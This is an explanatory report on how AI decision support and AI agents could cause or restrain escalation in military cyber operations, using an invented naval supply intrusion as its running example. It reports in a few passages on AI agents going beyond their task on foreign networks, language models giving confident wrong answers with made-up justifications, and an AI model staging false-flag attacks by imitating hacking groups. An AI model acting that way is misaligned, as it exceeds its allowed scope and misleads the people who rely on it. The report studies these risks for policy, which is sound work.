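# Escalation risk and responsibility for restraint in AI-supported military cyber operations

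## Background: cyber operations, AI decision support and escalation

A military cyber operation is an action that armed forces take through computer networks to protect their own systems or to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's. States carry out these operations in peacetime as well as in war and rarely admit to them, so a state that discovers one against itself must usually choose a response before it knows much about what happened. Armed forces have begun to make that choice with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) software, which sorts the evidence, suggests responses and sometimes takes action on the network. A state that relies on this software could set off a wider conflict that its leaders never wanted, and it might then be unclear who is responsible.

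### Espionage, preparation and disruption

Intruders in a military network may be spying, in which case they copy information and leave the system working. They may be securing access that would let them sabotage the system later, which officials call pre-positioning. Or they may be about to disrupt the system by stopping machines or by deleting or falsifying data.

All three can begin with the same intrusion because they require the same early steps. The intruders need a way in (such as a stolen password or a software flaw), an account with enough rights to move around, some idea of which machine does what, and a way to stay unnoticed. An account that can read a supply database can often change it too. A defender who finds intruders at this stage sees much the same traces whatever their purpose, and the government behind them may not yet have decided what that purpose is.

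Preparation for a cyberattack can begin long before any damage occurs. In December 2025, a cyberattack hit Polish energy and heating plants. Western intelligence services linked it to Turla, a hacking unit under Russia's security service, the FSB. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said preparation had begun about nine months earlier, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story. Anyone who had caught the intruders in those months would have found preparation but no damage, and would have had to guess what would follow.

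American officials describe something similar on a larger scale. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, told a House of Representatives committee that China had gone well beyond espionage and was placing disruptive capabilities inside critical infrastructure. These would let it interfere with military logistics and delay deployments. She said two state-sponsored groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, had persisted even after discovery. A week later, Rudd (2026), the head of US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, gave the Senate much the same account in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*. He said Chinese operators were embedding themselves in infrastructure to prepare for a crisis. Both officials were addressing committees that influence their budgets, which is a reason for some caution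 about their emphasis.

Even disruption can be hard to recognise from outside. President Trump said a cyberattack had caused the power cuts during the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. According to Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, experts thought cyber operations might have played a part, but that the physical strikes alone could plausibly explain the cuts.

### Offensive and defensive operations

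An offensive cyber operation disrupts, alters or destroys an adversary's systems or data, or gains access in order to do so. A defensive cyber operation protects a state's own networks, usually from inside them. Copying an adversary's files is neither if the intruders intend only to copy them. The classification therefore depends on intent, which the targeted state cannot see.

Governments and scholars define offensive cyber operations differently, and no single definition has won general acceptance, according to Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025). The US military's working definition includes gaining access to an adversary's systems as well as degrading or destroying them. Pouw and Pijpers's own definition requires that the actor take the initiative and seek a military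 advantage, and it excludes access alone. International law does not define the term. Its rules depend instead on whether an operation reaches a threshold such as "armed attack", and Pouw and Pijpers assume that the great majority of offensive cyber operations take place outside any armed conflict.

Most defensive work happens at home, where Cyber Command's protection teams help local staff secure military networks. The command also runs "hunt forward" missions abroad, in which its teams work with a partner country to search that country's networks for intruders. Rudd counted more than two dozen of these missions in 2025.

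The distinction between defensive and offensive operations matters as soon as a state finds intruders in its network. Removing them is defensive, while breaking into and disabling the computers they work from is offensive, even if the only motive is protection. Both are response options, the courses open to a state after a cyber incident, which range from doing nothing to using armed force. Offensive operations fall somewhere in the middle of that range. Sutton has described cyber as a way to give leaders choices below the level of armed conflict, before they turn to physical force. At the conference Otto covered, she said demand for such operations far exceeded supply.

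### What AI does in this work

AI can analyse data, recommend actions or act. Analysis software searches network records, picks out suspicious activity or takes malicious code apart, and people decide what the findings mean. Software that recommends actions ranks targets or compares courses of action, and a person chooses. Both are decision support systems because they leave the decision to a person. An AI agent carries out a series of actions by itself towards a goal that someone has set. Any of these systems may run on a language model, which is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write plans.

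Evidence of present use is strongest for analysis. NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models to help protect allied networks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November 2026, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) a month. That figure measures how much text the models read and wrote, but not how useful their answers were.

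Civilian agencies provide better evidence of quality. The European Union's cybersecurity agency and its emergency response team reviewed 27 software projects with models from several companies. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026). Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of one manufacturer's network equipment, while its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. These results are impressive, but finding software flaws is a favourable kind of problem because people can test whether a flaw is real, and no comparable test exists for a foreign government's intentions.

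US Cyber Command requested 5 million dollars for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal 2026 and 138 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). Its main reason is speed. Operators have to work through large volumes of data and "respond to threats faster than human operators alone can achieve", as the budget documents put it (quoted in Matishak, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, 2026). In the documents, the command also cites rivals, above all China, that are investing heavily in AI and putting American infrastructure at risk.

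The size of the jump is a poor measure of how fast the command's use of AI is growing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the 5 million was the command's first separate request for AI funding and came out of an existing operations budget. It was meant for trials of commercial products and for common data standards. An AI task force had already been working in the command since 2024. Both figures are requests, and the command expects the sum to fall to 124 million in fiscal 2028 and to about 50 million in each of the following two years.

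The spending plans cover all three roles. The command wants AI to process intelligence, track adversaries, speed up malware analysis, and automate parts of planning and target selection. It also wants to introduce AI agents. One stated aim is to make targeting faster, so the pressure for speed applies to offensive operations as well as to defence. It is harder to establish how much of this already works. Rudd told the Senate in April 2026 that many pilot projects were having an effect on operations. In September an official of the same command told Matishak that everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing.

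There is less public evidence that armed forces use AI to recommend responses to intrusions. Pouw and Pijpers describe systems that rank targets, simulate several courses of action and use data on the links between civilian and military networks to estimate whether an attack would be proportionate, but they name no force that relies on one. There are also reasons to doubt how well such systems would work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software may be able to estimate how long a fleet needs to refuel, but there are no accurate models for predicting what an enemy will do next, data on real wars are scarce, and some uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes. CSET also warns that language models can produce wrong information that sounds confident, along with made-up justifications,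 which may lead users to accept bad recommendations.

The US Army has begun to let AI agents work inside its own network under human supervision, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), from the news site DefenseScoop. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents have also entered training for offensive operations. Their use in this exercise, held in Estonia, shows interest in such agents but not operational use. Participants built and tested agents, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge, according to Zorz.

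The intruders may also have AI support. Sutton testified that industry reports from the previous six months showed hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using AI in their operations.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. "At least one side" is an important part of the definition, because the two may disagree about whether anything has changed. Each state has thresholds, limits whose crossing it treats as a reason for a stronger kind of response, and it may keep them vague or secret. Scholars dispute how often cyber operations lead to escalation at all. When escalation does happen, it takes one of these forms:

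- **Deliberate:** a state means to raise the stakes. Example: it shuts down the computers of a rival's naval port to force a concession.
- **Inadvertent:** a state does what it intended to do, but the other side reads the action as something worse. Example: it enters a rival's air-defence network only to spy, and the rival takes this for the opening of an air raid and puts its forces on alert.
- **Accidental:** the action itself is a mistake. Example: code written for one military server spreads to a hospital, and the other side retaliates.

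Inadvertent and accidental escalation are both unintended, but they call for different precautions. Inadvertent escalation happens when the other side misreads a state's actions, so the state needs to understand how those actions look to the other side and perhaps have a way to explain them. Accidental escalation results from a mistake, and a state can guard against it by testing its tools and tightly limiting what they can reach. AI could contribute to either. If a system mistakes spying for preparation for sabotage and staff believe it, they may recommend a response that the other side regards as unprovoked. An AI agent could also cause an accident by going beyond its task on a foreign network. But AI could also lower the risk, for instance by detecting intruders days earlier, leaving more time to think, or by finding evidence that they only copied files. That would strengthen the case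 for restraint, which means choosing, limiting or withholding a response so as to avoid escalation.

### The running example

In this invented incident, State A and State B are in a crisis over a disputed strait, and neither has yet fired on the other. One morning, State A's network staff find intruders in the system that its navy uses to schedule fuel, ammunition and spare parts. They suspect State B. The intruders have copied files and control an account that would let them alter or delete records, though they have altered nothing so far. Warships are due to start loading that evening, and the commander wants advice within six hours. The staff have an AI decision support system that can search the network's records, suggest who is responsible and rank possible responses, but it cannot carry out any of those responses.

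State B may only want to know when the ships will sail, as any navy would in a crisis, but the same account would also let it send their fuel to the wrong port. This concern has a real parallel. In September 2026, General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, warned that the American military's predictable supply chains had become vulnerable to adversaries with AI, as Otto reported.

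State A has these decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Who is behind the intrusion, and how sure are the staff? This judgement is called attribution.
2. Did the intruders come to spy, to prepare for sabotage or to disrupt the loading?
3. Which response options are open, how would State B read each of them, and what should State A tell it?
4. How far should the staff trust the system's recommendation, and what can they check in the time left?
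5. If State A uses AI agents in its response, which steps may they take without a person's approval?
6. Who has the authority to approve the response?
7. Who answers for it if the crisis gets worse?

In practice the decisions would overlap. If the staff remove the intruders at once, they protect the evening's loading, but they may lose the chance to identify the intruders and will alert State B if the intruders work for it. If the staff watch for a few more hours, the attribution may improve, but the navy's supplies stay exposed. State A needs to have settled its rules on agents and authority well before that morning, because six hours is too little time to write them.

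## When cyber operations escalate and when they do not

State A's staff need some idea of how cyber incidents usually end before they can judge how dangerous a response would be. So far, most have ended without escalating. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, found no case of a state answering another state's cyberattack with armed force.

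Scholars disagree about why cyber operations have rarely escalated. If the operations are too slow or too weak to escalate with, that pattern should largely hold in a crisis like State A's. It may not hold if escalation has been rare only because states have used them during decades of relative peace. Scholars who see little danger mainly count a conflict as escalating when it leaves cyberspace and turns violent, while those who see more danger also count the growing harm that states do to each other within cyberspace.

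### Why cyber operations may be poor tools of escalation

In 2017, senior American intelligence and military officials warned Congress that rivals with cyber weapons would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) asked why no such escalation had happened if the danger was so great. They gave four reasons, all based on the practical nature of the operations.

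A state may have no suitable cyber weapon ready. The same bomb works on a hangar or a factory, but attackers often have to tailor malicious code to particular software, and the code may do nothing to a system with a different update. They also need a way into the target network. The most valuable networks are often not connected to the internet, and the most reliable way into those is through a person on site, which is also the riskiest and most expensive way. Access doesn't last either. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities rarely lasted six months. Once an exchange begins, defenders close the gaps that attackers used, and attackers need time to find new ones. Borghard and Lonergan expect these pauses to give leaders time to cool down and consider other options.

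Even with the right tool, a state may achieve little. Most cyber operations affect data, and the victim can often undo the damage. The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies cut off 225,000 customers for several hours and caused no reported casualties. Borghard and Lonergan used Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, as a guide to the effects of a much worse outage. About 50 people died because of the long power cuts, far fewer than even a limited military campaign can kill. The comparison is rough because an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose the time and place.

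An attacker who uses a cyber tool shows the victim which flaw to repair and may lose an access point that was supplying intelligence. Leaders have to decide whether the damage to the victim is worth these losses. Victims need time to establish who attacked them, and may not want to reveal how they know.

A cyberattack can also escalate a conflict if the target responds with armed force, but leaders have had little reason to do so. As of 2019, there were no reported deaths directly caused by a cyberattack, so governments faced little public pressure to respond violently. Borghard and Lonergan found two armed responses: an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Both targeted groups with limited means of widening the conflict.

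One objection is that states can prepare their access years ahead, as American officials accuse China of doing. Borghard and Lonergan reply that defenders may find the access before a crisis, and that attackers will struggle to keep going after the first exchange. Their reply is strong for a long cyber campaign but weaker for a single well-timed attack. In the running example, the intruders already control an account that could disrupt the evening's loading, and they would need to use it only once.

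*Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, a 2023 book by the same two authors (Borghard published it under the name Erica Lonergan), again argues that secrecy and deniability give leaders time to think. But it makes an exception for operations that threaten the networks a state uses to control its nuclear weapons. Conventional and nuclear forces depend on some of the same digital systems, so an intruder could seem to threaten the nuclear forces without meaning to.

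### How a crisis can reverse the incentives

Healey and Jervis accept most of this for peacetime. They object that scholars have treated the calm as a permanent property of cyber operations, when it depends on the state of relations between the countries involved. They describe four mechanisms, each with its own conditions.

| Mechanism | When it operates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Relative peace, or a dispute that all sides strongly want to limit | Leaders use a cyber operation in place of armed force, and tension falls |
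| Spark | Growing competition over networks on which whole economies depend | A reckless or mistaken cyber operation itself causes a crisis |
| Pull out the big guns | An acute crisis that began over something else | Leaders accept risks they used to avoid and order more damaging operations |
| Escalation inversion | An acute crisis in which war looks likely | Each side sees an advantage in striking first |

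Relations between the United States and Iran offer examples of cyber operations relieving pressure to escalate. In June 2019, the United States chose a cyber operation over an airstrike. In September 2020, the New York Times reported that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large direct retaliation against the United States but was letting cyber activity continue.

The argument that cyber operations could spark a war rests on a long trend. Healey and Jervis count no American troops in the central cyber force in 1988, 25 in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and incidents became more serious over the same period. They argue that the spread of computers does not fully explain this, because states also took bigger risks with old techniques. Hackers had been stealing emails for decades before Russia released stolen ones to influence the 2016 American election. This is a fair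 point, but it shows only that cyber conflict has intensified, and none of it had yet sparked a war.

Escalation inversion matters most for State A. An attacker who expects a war also expects the other side to tighten its defences, so a tool that works now may soon stop working. Borghard and Lonergan treat this short life as a reason to save the tool for a more important occasion. In a crisis that looks like the start of a war, that occasion has arrived, and the tool's short life becomes a reason to use it at once. This incentive depends far more on whether leaders believe a first strike might succeed than on whether it would. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a conflict with a major cyberattack were "enormous".

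Healey and Jervis suspect that cyber conflict tends to amplify disturbances instead of damping them. They give these reasons:

- Attackers seem to have the advantage.
- A victim can't easily distinguish defence, spying and preparation for sabotage.
- Many states and private groups take part, where the Cold War had two main players.
- States use their capabilities constantly, and expect to get away with it.
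- Networks are so complex that even experts cannot reliably predict the effects of an attack.

They call this conclusion preliminary, and the fact that cyber operations have led to little escalation so far counts against it. They reply that the system may not yet have reached its tipping point, which no one can check in advance.

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham warn that a state might correctly detect preparations for an attack and use force first because it fears the consequences of waiting. It might also mistake spying for such preparations and pre-empt an attack that nobody had planned. State A's evidence so far is consistent with both spying and preparations for an attack.

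### Persistent engagement and its critics

Since 2018, US Cyber Command has followed a strategy called persistent engagement, in which its forces continually disrupt adversaries' cyber operations instead of waiting to respond to them. Supporters argue that this makes cyberspace more stable. They say cyber forces are always in contact, so a state that holds back only loses ground through many small thefts and intrusions. They also argue that each side learns from repeated contact what the other will tolerate, and that limits emerge without a treaty.

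Limits of this kind have a precedent. Fischerkeller (2021) notes in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* that the United States and the Soviet Union learned many of their Cold War rules of prudence by watching each other's behaviour. American and Soviet scholars later judged that such rules had more influence than formal declarations, at least where each state saw them as serving its own interest.

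Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that rival cyber forces will learn the same rules. Each side regards its own operations as acceptable and the other's as treachery. Several parts of one government may also act at once. For example, China would have trouble seeing restraint if the American military held back as a signal while prosecutors indicted Chinese hackers and another military unit entered Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war.

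Healey and Snyder mainly distinguish between balanced competition and competition for dominance. In balanced competition, neither side expects to win outright, so each can decide for itself that escalation isn't worth it. When each side hopes to dominate, losing is much worse, and both may take greater risks before giving way. Healey and Snyder think American policy is moving towards dominance, and quote the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber, who said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain".

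Healey and Snyder say that eight years of persistent engagement have brought no obvious fall in hostile activity. This counts against a strategy meant to bring stability, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how much activity there would have been without the strategy, and some successes may be secret. The drop they do identify followed political pressure. After the Obama administration made Chinese theft of commercial secrets a central issue in relations with Beijing, officials and the security company FireEye saw a sharp decline in such theft.

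The two sides agree that leaders should not count on cyber operations to calm a military crisis, and this matters more to State A than their dispute. Fischerkeller helped develop the theory behind persistent engagement, but he limits its claim of stability to everyday competition. He defines a military crisis by a major national stake, a higher chance of war and a sense of urgency.

Fischerkeller is particularly sceptical of reversible operations, which disable a system in ways the attacker can undo. American military doctrine treats these as less risky, but he thinks an opponent in a crisis may see one as a sign of weak commitment and push harder. His argument comes from Cold War bargaining theory, which is about making an opponent back down. If State A only wants its ships loaded on time, looking slightly less committed may do it little harm.

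### What surveys and wargames show

Survey evidence suggests that people see cyberattacks as less serious than physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks on the United States that caused the same damage, such as the destruction of a power plant, by different means. Respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force when the means was a cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider saw this as evidence of a firebreak, a clear line in people's minds between cyber conflict and armed conflict.

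Healey and Jervis see a risk in the same result, because an adversary has more reason to try a destructive cyberattack if Americans would react mildly to it. Both readings could be correct, since the public's restraint might prevent a violent reply to the first attack but also make that attack more likely.

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). Respondents considered a crisis between two invented nuclear powers with similar military strength and a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents had cyber responses available. They concluded that cyber operations offered an "offramp", a way to harm an opponent and send a message without using military force, and that even states with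 more aggressive attitudes tended to avoid a military response when they had this alternative.

Fischerkeller found a problem in the survey's design. Before seeing any options, respondents had to say whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate, and the researchers had already classified some of the cyber options as de-escalatory. The survey could therefore show that respondents who wanted to de-escalate chose options the researchers considered de-escalatory, but not how the other country would react. Jensen and Valeriano acknowledged elsewhere that this question remained open.

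Another experiment, with 800 people recruited online, gave a more mixed result. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that participants chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time, and their choices seemed to depend on the type of government in the scenario. It is therefore risky for State A to assume that State B's leaders would be as restrained as survey participants elsewhere.

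Government officials have seemed more worried than the public. Schneider studied wargames held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In them, 150 to 200 American officials and experts managed an international crisis using every instrument of national power. In five of the six games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after they had begun conventional strikes. They often said that a cyberattack might escalate the crisis, even to nuclear war. The games are evidence of restraint, since this fear kept players from launching cyberattacks sooner, but they are also evidence that officials like these might take an opponent's cyberattack very seriously.

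Data on real incidents also point towards restraint. Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness studied cyber incidents between 2000 and 2014 and found that rivals responded mostly to minor ones, and with about the same severity. Fischerkeller checked the disputes in their data against the usual scholarly definition of a crisis and found that none qualified. State A therefore has good evidence about how rivals respond in ordinary conditions but very little about a crisis like this one.

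### Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2016 election

Stuxnet was malicious code that the United States and Israel used to destroy centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Its makers designed it for the model of industrial controller used there. It spread to computers around the world but did physical damage only at Natanz. Borghard and Lonergan cite it to show how specialised a destructive cyber weapon has to be.

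As their theory would predict, Iran did not answer Stuxnet with armed force. But according to Healey and Jervis, Iran had mostly used its hackers against dissidents before Stuxnet, and afterwards rushed to build a force it could use abroad. Iranian hackers later flooded American banks' websites with traffic. An assessment made a few weeks after Stuxnet would have missed most of this response, which is one reason the two camps can disagree about the same case.

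NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread far beyond its target. It cost the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx about 300 million dollars each, and the total damage was an estimated 10 billion dollars. Borghard and Lonergan point out that despite this damage, no victim treated the attack as an act of war. Healey and Jervis regard the worldwide spread as a mistake that surprised the Russians too.

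It is the clearest large example of spillover, meaning effects on systems or people that were not the target. Governments did not escalate in response, but this was in peacetime. Fischerkeller warns that people who would accept in normal times that an incident was an accident are more likely to find it suspicious in a crisis. If State A's response shut down a civilian port in State B while State A's warships were loading, State B would have to decide whether to believe it was a mistake.

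The 2016 American election shows how two states can each believe they are only responding to the other. American intelligence agencies concluded that President Putin interfered partly because he blamed the United States for the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. The interference caused outrage in the United States, and American cyber forces later disrupted a Russian online propaganda group. The exchange never became violent, but Putin seems to have been wrong to blame the United States for the leak.

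Cyber operations played a smaller part in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than many people had expected. One suggested reason, given in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), is that Russia's hackers had too little warning to prepare. If so, the case supports Borghard and Lonergan's claim that states often lack a suitable operation when they want one. It also suggests that this source of restraint could weaken if preparation became faster.

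### Which restraints AI weakens

Lohn, a researcher at CSET, examined how AI would change each of the main arguments about cyber conflict. He found 44 likely effects, many of which oppose one another, and he calls his judgements preliminary. They are still useful for comparison with Borghard and Lonergan's four reasons for restraint.

AI seems most likely to weaken the restraint that comes from slow preparation. Lohn expects it to speed up work such as finding software flaws and taking programs apart to see how they function. An attack that once took months to prepare might then be ready in time for an invasion that lasts days. The pauses between rounds, which were supposed to let leaders calm down, could also shrink. But a campaign moves only as fast as its slowest step. Attackers must still set up accounts and servers that no one can trace to them, and AI may do little to speed up a human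 agent's journey to an isolated network.

If attackers can find new flaws easily, they also lose less by using a tool that reveals one, which removes a reason for restraint in peacetime. In a crisis, however, easy discovery could reduce the pressure to act, because a state that expects to regain access next week has less reason to strike tonight. Lohn also sees a possible opposite effect, in which AI helps defenders find and close flaws sooner and so increases the pressure on attackers to use them. Nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger, and it could differ from one network to another.

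The limited damage of cyber operations is now less certain to restrain escalation. With more attempts, at least one is more likely to succeed when a commander needs it, so leaders may begin to rely on cyber operations for more important goals. Healey and Snyder think AI is already making networks more vulnerable and attacks more capable. They consider a cyber version of mutual nuclear deterrence slightly more plausible than before, though still unlikely.

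More operations also mean more chances of crossing a threshold by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation independently has a one in 1,000 chance of crossing one. The chance that at least one of *n* operations does so is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 100 operations and 63 per cent for 1,000, even though the risk per operation stays the same.

Real cyber operations are not independent of one another. Lohn points out that a victim may tolerate one attack but not a second on the same target. A public may become numb to constant attacks, or it may lose patience and support a military response to a series of ordinary incidents. So a state could cross the threshold for escalation through the number of its operations, even if each one alone would stay below it.

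If AI makes cyberattacks easier, it also makes them a more convenient form of retaliation. A government that can hit back quickly through a network has less need of missiles, so the conflict may be more likely to stay in cyberspace. This would preserve Borghard and Lonergan's last restraint, the reluctance to answer a cyberattack with armed force. But it would help State A only if State B also saw the cyber reply as less serious than an armed attack. Lohn also warns that cyber operations' reputation for safety may encourage leaders to use them when escalation is most likely.

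AI also adds a source of error. Commanders may hand decisions to an AI agent that isn't reliable enough for the job, because it is fast or because there are too many agents to supervise. In 2025 Lohn judged AI to be poor at predicting how people would react to its actions, particularly if its training data came mostly from the attacker's own culture. He thought better data might improve its predictions.

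Finally, State A may get less warning. If intruders can damage a network sooner after entering it, defenders have less time to notice them. Lohn expects the warning time from political signs to shrink much less, because governments still have to make speeches and move troops. State A's staff should therefore read diplomatic reports alongside network records.

### Signs that a situation has become dangerous

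There are too few cases to test whether any set of warning signs is reliable. The signs below come from conditions these authors describe and are better used to prompt discussion than to calculate a score.

- Leaders on either side see a vital interest at stake, think war has become more likely and feel short of time. These are the three features by which Fischerkeller defines a crisis, and State A's dispute over the strait has all of them.
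- The intrusion reaches something that a state would need in the first hours of a war, such as its supply system, command networks or satellites. Nuclear command networks are the most serious case, even if the intruder only came to look.
- An adviser argues for acting now because the access will soon disappear. This may be true, but State B's advisers could be saying the same about the account in State A's supply system.
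- The other side starts taking risks that it used to avoid, for example by damaging systems on which it had only spied, or by using up access that it had kept secret for years.
- Incidents are arriving faster than staff can investigate them, so that leaders begin to respond to the general pattern instead of to any one event.
- Neither government has a quick way to tell the other that something was a mistake.

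The intruders have altered nothing so far. If State B is responsible, this is some evidence that it still wants to limit the dispute. The evidence is weaker than it would be in peacetime, because someone planning to disrupt the evening's loading would also have reason to wait.

State A should look for the same signs on its own side. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American naval commanders followed standard procedure in using depth charges against Soviet submarines, some of which carried nuclear weapons. Healey and Jervis expect cyber teams to have even more freedom than those commanders did. Before the commander chooses a response, the staff should find out which of State A's teams are already inside State B's networks and whether they are still working under orders written before the crisis.

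## Establishing who attacked and with what intent

State A's staff suspect State B and fear sabotage. These are separate judgements, and each needs its own evidence. An intercepted order might prove that State B sent the intruders without showing whether it wanted to read the loading schedule or sabotage it.

### How investigators identify an intruder

Attribution can mean tracing an intrusion to a computer, to the people who used it or to the party ultimately responsible. Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that the kind that matters depends on the decision being made. Staff who want to block a connection need to know which computer it comes from, but a government that wants to protest needs to know who gave the order.

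Attribution usually starts with traces in the network. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a practitioner's guide, lists six kinds of evidence investigators can weigh: the victim, the apparent aim, the intruders' methods, their software, personal traces and the computers they worked through. State A's staff would ask who wants a navy's supply records and what the intruders looked at first. They would compare the methods and software with catalogues of known hacking groups, and search for slips such as a reused account name.

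The traces an intruder leaves on a network seldom reveal who gave the order. To find out, governments also draw on intercepted communications, informants, past behaviour and the current political situation. For example, a network record may show that someone copied a file, and an intercepted message may show which ministry had asked for it.

Naming a state as the attacker is also a political act. Lin notes that deciding who is responsible raises questions of law and policy as well as fact, and the legal test for holding a state responsible is separate from the analysts' confidence. Governments often do not disclose their reasoning. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official accusations mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence. Attackers, for their part, cannot be sure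 that they have hidden their identity, and Lin thinks any hope of deterring them rests on this risk of exposure.

### What AI speeds up and how often it is right

Lohn expects AI to help by combining more data from more complicated sources, so that attributions that now take months or years might be finished in time to affect a decision. In State A's case, software could compare thousands of login records with past incidents within the six hours. It could not supply evidence that nobody had collected, such as an intercepted order, or decide whether accusing State B was worth the diplomatic damage.

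Researchers have tested whether language models can name the group behind an attack. The results vary widely, even for the same model.

| Source | Test | Model | Correct group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | CTI-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 74% |
| | AthenaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% |
| | | GPT-5.4 | 33% |
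| *AURA* (2025) | Its own test | GPT-4o | 63% |
| | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% |
| *CyLens* (2025) | Its own test | CyLens-8B, a small specialised model | 84% |
| | | GPT-4o | 40% |

Scoring rules explain some of the variation. CTI-Bench can also give credit for naming a related group, which raises Sonnet 4.6's score from 86 to 94 per cent. But the figures in the table exclude that credit, so the gap between 86 and 47 per cent probably has more to do with the questions. CTI-Bench has only 50 attribution questions, each worth two percentage points. Berriche and colleagues also found that the two tests ranked ten models in quite different orders, so either ranking is a poor guide for an armed force choosing a system.

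Even the higher scores may overstate how well the models would identify a real attacker. In an example from CTI-Bench, the model reads a written account of an attack campaign with the group's name removed. A human analyst has already selected the relevant facts for that account, whereas State A's staff have raw records and may face a group that is not in any catalogue. Newer models may score higher on finished reports, but this difference would remain.

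Models are better at identifying the attacker's country than the specific group. In the *AURA* tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right country 83 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the group. Knowing the country may be enough for a diplomatic protest, but it is weaker evidence of intent, because groups from one country can have different jobs. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Chinese group Volt Typhoon used a hidden network of hijacked devices to prepare for attacks on infrastructure, while another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, used a different one for spying.

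### Shared networks, shared tools and false flags

Intruders are harder to trace when they connect through other people's hijacked routers and office equipment, because the victim sees the addresses of those devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes that most Chinese-linked groups now work this way and that several groups may share one network. If they do, finding a known relay points to several possible intruders. The NCSC's *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices* (2026) warns that these traces disappear as quickly as defenders discover them.

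Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, describes an extreme recent case in which the group could build a new chain of relays in less than two minutes and used each for about four hours. State A's staff have six hours, so such a chain could be gone before they finish their advice. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, still connected the activity to Volt Typhoon and notified hundreds of victims. They noticed that the group consistently reserved particular types of device for particular positions in the chain. An attacker's habits can therefore remain recognisable after its addresses change, but the researchers were studying activity that went back to late 2023.

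AI may weaken the evidence from attackers' habits as well. Lohn points out that if Russian and Chinese hackers use the same model to write an attack script, the script will do little to distinguish them. Investigators may not be able to trace the script to a model either. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026) prove that in realistic settings nobody can reliably tell which language model produced a given output, even with unlimited data. A company that runs a model on its own servers may still have records of who used it, but attackers can avoid leaving such records by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

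An attacker can also stage a false flag by leaving evidence that points to someone else. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave one AI model the public profiles of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had it imitate them in attacks on simulated networks defended by AI agents. The model broke into the business network in all ten attempts, and 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques it used there matched the profile it was imitating. It failed to take over the military network in any of ten attempts.

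Balassone and colleagues conclude that attribution based on attackers' habits is collapsing, but their figures do not support so strong a claim. A match means less if other groups use the same techniques, and the percentage does not measure whether experienced analysts would be fooled. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the AI used the same defensive tool against its owners, although none of the profiles it was imitating called for this. An analyst who noticed that might suspect a common source behind apparently different groups.

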